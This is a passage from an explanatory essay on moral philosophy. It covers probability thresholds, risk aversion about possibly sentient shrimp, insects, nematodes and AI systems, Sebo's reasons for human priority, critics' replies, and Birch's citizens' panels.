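Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse this view, because it is still timid. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help. Tarsney (2023) shows more generally, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, that if we reject all fanatical gambles, we have to give up at least one of three plausible principles: that preferences aren't circular, that any outcome can be made better or worse, and a weak version of the rule that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens.

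These arguments show that the threshold view has implications that are hard to accept, but so does fanaticism. Someone who finds it absurd to let microbes take priority might reasonably reject one of Tarsney's principles rather than accept fanaticism.

### Risk aversion without a threshold

Researchers at Rethink Priorities have studied ways to be cautious about risk without using a threshold. In their main example, we can either spare 100 million farmed shrimp a little suffering each or greatly improve the lives of 1,000 people. Helping the shrimp does a million units of good if shrimp are sentient, which they assume is 10% likely. Helping the people is certain to do 40,000 units of good. Helping the shrimp therefore has the higher expected value, at 100,000 units compared with 40,000.

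If we are averse to the worst outcomes, the shrimp win by more, because we give extra weight to the worst possibility, that shrimp are sentient and suffering in vast numbers. The researchers' model does this by squaring the probability of the better outcome, in which shrimp feel nothing. The 90% chance that they feel nothing then counts as 81%, so the chance that they suffer counts as 19%, and the shrimp win by 190,000 to 40,000.

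If we are instead averse to making no difference, helping the people comes out ahead. We square the 10% chance that helping the shrimp achieves anything, which reduces it to 1% and gives helping the shrimp a value of 10,000, against 40,000 for helping the people. At a 20% chance of sentience, the two options would tie. Critics object that people with this attitude care more about their own role in doing good than about how the world goes. The researchers answer that anyone can also care about how many possible futures our actions improve.

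We could also be averse to ambiguity, meaning that we avoid betting when we don't know the odds. Two people may both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one because she has watched it land heads about half the time in 1,000 flips, and the other because she knows nothing about it. The first has better grounds for a bet. Our estimates for shrimp, insects and AI systems are more like the second person's guess. Ambiguity aversion is therefore a reason to help humans, or to pay for research into which animals are sentient.

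We can apply the same squaring to the million beings that each have a 0.1% chance of being sentient. The table gives the value of sparing each of them one unit of suffering if it is sentient.

| Attitude to risk | Chances independent | All stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (expected value) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes | About 1,000 | About 2,000 |
| Averse to making no difference | About 1,000 | 1 |

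If each being's chance of being sentient is independent of the others', attitudes to risk hardly matter, because we know roughly how much good we will do. If either all of the beings are sentient or none are, aversion to the worst outcomes doubles the value of helping them, while aversion to making no difference almost eliminates it. Anyone who urges caution about sentience should therefore specify whether they mean avoiding the worst outcomes or avoiding making no difference.

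Aversion to making no difference doesn't rule out fanaticism. If we square probabilities, a large enough population can still make up for any tiny chance of sentience, though it has to be much larger. The insects, with a 30% chance of sentience, count for three trillion humans on expected value and 900 billion if we square that chance. A hundred quintillion nematodes, with a one-in-a-hundred-million chance and the same moral weight of a millionth of a human's, count for a million humans on expected value but only a hundredth of one after squaring. For these populations, squaring has much the same effect as a threshold, because the nematodes count for almost nothing and the insects still outweigh us.

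### Which beings a threshold excludes

The thresholds that Sebo and Long report are all far too low to exclude insects. Given Sebo's estimate of the probability that insects are sentient, only a threshold above 20% would exclude them.

It is harder to say whether AI systems meet a threshold of 0.1%. Sebo and Long's sceptical calculation of the chance of AI sentience for 2030 only just reaches it. Someone convinced that consciousness must be biological, who puts the chance at about one in 38,000, could ignore AI systems under a threshold of one in ten thousand but not under a threshold of one in a million.

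Microbes are the clearest candidates for exclusion. Sebo finds it plausible that he is often permitted to neglect the risk of harming the microbes in his body, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that his basis for this is unclear. A probability threshold below which possible sentience may be ignored would give him a basis, but he takes no position in *The Moral Circle* on whether to adopt one.

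But a threshold makes a great deal depend on estimates nobody can make precisely. Suppose we set it at 0.1% and give a sentient nematode a millionth of a human's moral weight. A hundred quintillion nematodes would count for nothing if each had a 0.09% chance of sentience. At 0.1%, they would count as much as a hundred billion humans, more than twelve times the human population. The 0.5% that Rethink Priorities' researchers used as an illustration would put nematodes above the threshold, and Sebo's one in a hundred million would put them far below it.

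## Whether Sebo's replies justify putting humans first

None of the proposed thresholds excludes insects, so anyone who weighs beings by their probability of sentience and adds up their welfare must still decide what we owe them. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo advises utilitarians to accept in theory that insects, microbes or AI systems can take priority over humans. He also gives practical reasons why humans might still come first for now.

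### The argument from bias

Sebo's defence in theory is that self-interest and our other biases would make the conclusion seem implausible even if it were true. If he is right, its apparent absurdity is very weak evidence against it. Suppose people would be 99% likely to find it absurd if it were false, and 95% likely if it were true. Someone who thought it 50% likely to be true, and then noticed how absurd it seemed, should lower that figure only to 49%. But the bias argument can't raise the figure. The same biases would also make it seem absurd that rocks have interests and are numerous enough to outweigh us, and that is presumably false.

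The bias argument might also undermine the case for expanding moral concern, because that case rests on intuitions too. These include the intuitions that hurting an animal for fun is wrong, that a risk of harming someone counts against an action, and that two million happy people are better than one million who are only slightly happier. In *The Moral Circle*, Sebo calls our moral faculties "outdated". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask whether our moral intuitions here might be as unreliable as intuitions about throwing rocks would be if applied to photons at the edge of a black hole. If all our moral intuitions were that unreliable, we would have no reason to accept Sebo's premises either.

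A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. Self-interest can explain why we rank ourselves above insects, but it can't easily explain why people object to cruelty that gives them cheap meat. Intuitions that go against our interests are harder to dismiss as self-serving, so the argument undermines human priority more than concern for animals. Still, some biases favour expanding moral concern. For example, we sympathise easily with animals that have large eyes and with chatbots that talk fluently, whether or not they feel anything. Our trouble with large numbers affects both sides, since nobody can picture the two million happy people any better than the quadrillions of ants.

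We can remove self-interest by imagining a choice between saving a herd of elephants and saving a vast number of ants. People who would still save the elephants aren't favouring their own species, but they may be favouring large mammals or failing to grasp how many ants there are.

Sebo ends his book with another way to reduce bias, which is to imagine being born into a future where digital minds hold power over biological ones and are unsure whether biological minds matter. Most of us would want the digital minds to take our interests into account. We would probably also want some protection against having our interests outweighed, however many digital minds there were. The exercise therefore supports giving nonhumans moral consideration more clearly than it supports adding up everyone's welfare.

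### Practical reasons to favour humans

Sebo's first practical reply is that we know fairly well how to improve human lives, but we don't know how to make sure that insects' lives are good on balance, since insects have huge numbers of young and most of them die early.

Where our money does the most good depends on how many insects it can help, not on how many exist. If an insect has a 30% chance of being sentient and would have a millionth of a human's moral weight if it were, about 3.3 million insects count as much as one person. If a charity can help only a million insects for what it costs to help one person to a comparable degree, helping the person does more good. The comparison also depends on how likely we are to help rather than harm. If a project has a 55% chance of helping insects and a 45% chance of harming them just as much, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be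 if it were certain to help. It would then have to reach 33 million insects to match helping one person.

Sebo calls this reply plausible but not decisive, because we can learn more. The reply is also weaker where we already control the animals' lives. Insect farmers can look for less painful ways to kill their insects without understanding how a wild ecosystem works. Sebo also distinguishes, in discussing microbes, between knowing nothing about how to help and knowing very little. If we know nothing, we can set their welfare aside, but if we know even a little, we have to include it in the calculation, though it may not change the result.

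Sebo's next reason is that human survival affects the far future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years, and if humans survive long enough, they might spread happy minds, probably artificial ones, far beyond it. So even if a warmer planet with more insects had more welfare in the short term, climate change could still be bad overall, because it makes human extinction more likely.

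This is a reason to protect civilisation, but not to put every human interest first. Treating a rare disease of old age, for example, does little to help humanity survive. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities to avoid Pascal's bugging may also be unable to use this reply, since most individual choices have only a tiny chance of affecting whether humanity survives. Sebo admits that the reply spares utilitarians one surprising conclusion by relying on another.

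We also have to look after ourselves in order to help others. In *The Moral Circle*, Sebo applies this to the whole species, which he thinks is still at an early stage of its education and development. He concludes that we have a right and a duty to give ourselves some priority. The duty covers things like health, schools and stable institutions, which make us better able to help, but not luxuries that don't. A right to favour ourselves could cover more, but a utilitarian can't treat that right as basic and has to show that respecting it does the most good.

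Sebo also thinks we may favour some beings because of our special relationships with them, including our families, people nearby whom we are better able to help, and those we have harmed. The last group includes many animals, since humans harm and kill tens of billions of domesticated animals and hundreds of billions of wild ones every year. Relationships would also have to count for a lot to offset the numbers. Even if we counted every human ten times over because of our ties to other humans, insects that outweigh humanity by 375 to 1 would still outweigh it by more than 37 to 1.

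Sebo also recommends policies that benefit humans and nonhumans alike, such as ending factory farming and developing AI slowly and carefully. Where such policies exist, we can adopt them without settling how much an insect matters. But which policies benefit everyone depends on who counts. On the soil-animal critic's figures, encouraging people to eat less meat does far more harm to nematodes than good to farmed animals, so even ending factory farming might harm nonhumans overall. And choosing only policies that also benefit humans would give humans a veto over policies that help nonhumans.

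Finally, Sebo thinks that even utilitarians should follow a pluralist morality in practice, one that considers rights, virtues and relationships as well as welfare. Utilitarians sometimes need to respect rights to promote welfare, and a shared framework lets them work with people who reject utilitarianism. This is a good reason not to sacrifice people because of a calculation about ants, especially when the inputs are so uncertain. But pluralism doesn't determine how much weight rights should have against welfare, or whether insects have rights too. Utilitarians also have reason to be pluralists because it leads to better results, so they would lose that reason if another approach led to better ones.

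### How long humans come first

Sebo acknowledges that several of these reasons are temporary. He thinks humans might have a right to put themselves first "for now", but should become more capable of altruism over time. If humans ever become able to devote most of their resources to nonhumans sustainably, he says, they might have a duty to do so. They might then have to live mainly in service of others.

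In the 2023 paper, Sebo goes further and expects that the best future population would probably be either a much larger number of much smaller beings or a much smaller number of much larger ones, such as advanced AI systems, rather than beings like us. He notes that our preference for something in between depends on our own position. A few enormous minds would see a large human population as a repugnant conclusion, while a vast number of tiny minds would see us as what the philosopher Robert Nozick called utility monsters, beings who get so much from resources that utilitarians must keep giving them more.

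### The charge that Sebo's advice is too mild

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Sebo's near-term advice doesn't match his principles. They start from four views that *The Moral Circle* treats as having a real chance of being true. The earlier example of the two ants relied on three of them: insects and future AI systems have moral standing, all beings with moral standing have an equal stake in life, and welfare adds up. The fourth is that equal interests count equally, regardless of a being's species, what it is made of, or where or when it lives.

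If all four are true, an insect living a million years from now matters as much as a person alive today, and a hive of ten million insects matters far more than a thousand people. If microbes matter morally too, taking antibiotics looks terribly wrong.

Sebo could reply that we have special ties to other humans and know better how to help them. The reviewers designed their trolley case to exclude these reasons, since the person on the track is a stranger from another country and the two ants may come from your own garden.

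Discounting for uncertainty slightly weakens the case for saving the two ants. If an ant has a 30% chance of moral standing, and as great a stake in life as a person if it does, two ants count for 0.6 of a person and it takes four to outweigh the stranger. If we also give the equal-stake view only a 10% chance of being true, and count ants for nothing if it is false, it takes 34 ants.

The reviewers also raise the choice between a stranger and ten million ants, which the book doesn't explicitly address. Suppose each ant has only a millionth of a human's moral weight. With the reviewers' illustrative 10% chance of sentience, the ants together count for exactly one person. With a 30% chance, which is within Sebo's range for insects, they count for three. A reader who applied the expected weight formula would have no reason to prefer the stranger at 10% and would have to save the ants at 30%.

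The book's advice is much gentler, recommending that we make at least some sacrifices for nonhumans while still meeting our own needs. The reviewers ask why Sebo assumes that we should meet our own needs. If fish and insects together matter far more than we do, they say, the world "blisters with atrocities", and his advice is like telling a murderous slave owner to beat and lynch people slightly less often. They suspect that he is holding back to avoid losing readers. They also wish he would describe the future he has in mind, which might be one where a few humans in protective suits look after a planet of flourishing microbes, or where humans are the beloved but shackled pets of superior beings.

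Sebo's conduct at home also seems mild. When Vox asked how he deals with bugs in his home, he said that for him, taking insect welfare seriously means reducing harm to insects. Someone could agree with that while giving insects very little weight.

Sebo doesn't appear to have replied to the review. Schwitzgebel announced a draft of it on his blog in August 2025, and *Ethics* published it in April 2026. Sebo's March 2026 curriculum vitae lists no response, though it lists a forthcoming chapter with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, "The Ant You Can Save", and a planned paper on setting priorities among bats, bees and bots.

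Some of what Sebo has said elsewhere bears on the charge. In *Who Matters* (Norton Learning Blog, 2026), an interview with his publisher, he says that a short book about big issues can't cover any one topic in full detail. He told Sentientism, which interviews people about their moral views, that his own arguments had "surprisingly and distressingly" committed him to potentially giving some consideration to plants, fungi and microbes. In his essay comparing his book with Jonathan Birch's, he argues that it helps to have some works that set radical long-term goals and others that recommend moderate next steps.

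Sebo has therefore been open about his radical conclusions, especially in the 2023 paper. But the reviewers are right that he doesn't explain in the book how to decide when interests conflict and no policy benefits everyone.

### Accepting the result or rejecting a premise

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue only that if certain common views about moral standing are true, humanity should lose much of its priority. We can accept the views and the result, or find the result so absurd that we reject at least one of the views. The reviewers take no side, because one of them is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, and the other would rather replace or qualify the views.

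The economist Bryan Caplan rejects the premise that animal suffering is morally important. In his blog post *Ethics and Insecticide*, he argues that if it were, insect suffering would be too, and driving a car or building a house would be monstrous, which he finds absurd. But he could avoid that conclusion without dismissing all animal suffering. He could deny that small harms to insects add up to a large wrong and still object to how farms treat pigs.

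Other reviewers of *The Moral Circle* ask how far the circle should expand. *The moral light cone*, an excerpt from a review forthcoming in *Ethics, Policy & Environment*, describes Sebo's moral circle as exploding rather than expanding, since there could be limitless digital minds. Semplici (2026), in *Expanding the “moral circle”. How far?*, asks whether a being must experience embodied agency and responsibility to enter the circle. Requiring embodied agency might exclude chatbots, but ants have bodies and act. Requiring responsibility would exclude ants, but it would also seem to exclude human babies.

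### Birch's citizens' panels

Jonathan Birch offers an alternative that avoids multiplying. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a "sentience candidate" if, given the evidence, there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient and we know enough to design precautions. When a policy puts a sentience candidate at risk, he thinks it is reckless not to consider which precautions would be proportionate. A panel of randomly selected citizens would then advise the government on each proposed precaution, asking whether it is permissible in principle, reduces the risk to an acceptable level, goes no further than necessary, and is consistent with how we treat similar cases.

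Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates. He makes nematodes, spiders and insect larvae research priorities, and dismisses the case for sentience in plants and microbes as too speculative. This keeps microbes from dominating our priorities without requiring a numerical threshold. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it unclear why the evidence for insects is good enough when the evidence for plants is not. Some scientists defend plant sentience, and some leading theories of consciousness don't support the argument from brain structure that Birch relies on for insects.

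They also doubt that the panels would work. Birch suggests 150 to 450 members, which is too many for a real discussion. The science is technical, and if experts decide which options the panel considers, the most important step is no longer democratic.

The reviewers' main objection is that human panels would favour humans. Large numbers of insects and other animals die in London every year, and the city has far more animals than people, yet no ordinary panel would think it proportionate to demolish London to save them. The reviewers ask what in Birch's principles justifies that verdict. They suggest that an alien who knew our science and moral theories and applied Birch's precautions impartially might give humans much less priority than a panel would.

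Sebo has a related worry, which he credits to the legal scholar John Adenitire, that a single reasonable view favouring the status quo could block reform, because Birch wants policies that every reasonable view can accept as fair. The consistency test may also hinder reform. Birch suggests that because we accept farming mammals and birds under certain welfare standards, we should perhaps accept farming other sentience candidates under equivalent ones.

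On the other hand, Birch's approach has already changed the law. In 2021, a working group he led recommended that the UK government include octopuses, crabs and their relatives in its animal welfare legislation, and the government agreed. One could also defend his panels as a fair way to decide what a government may require of people who disagree about ethics. On that defence, a panel could legitimately refuse to demolish London even if the alien were right about how much the insects matter.
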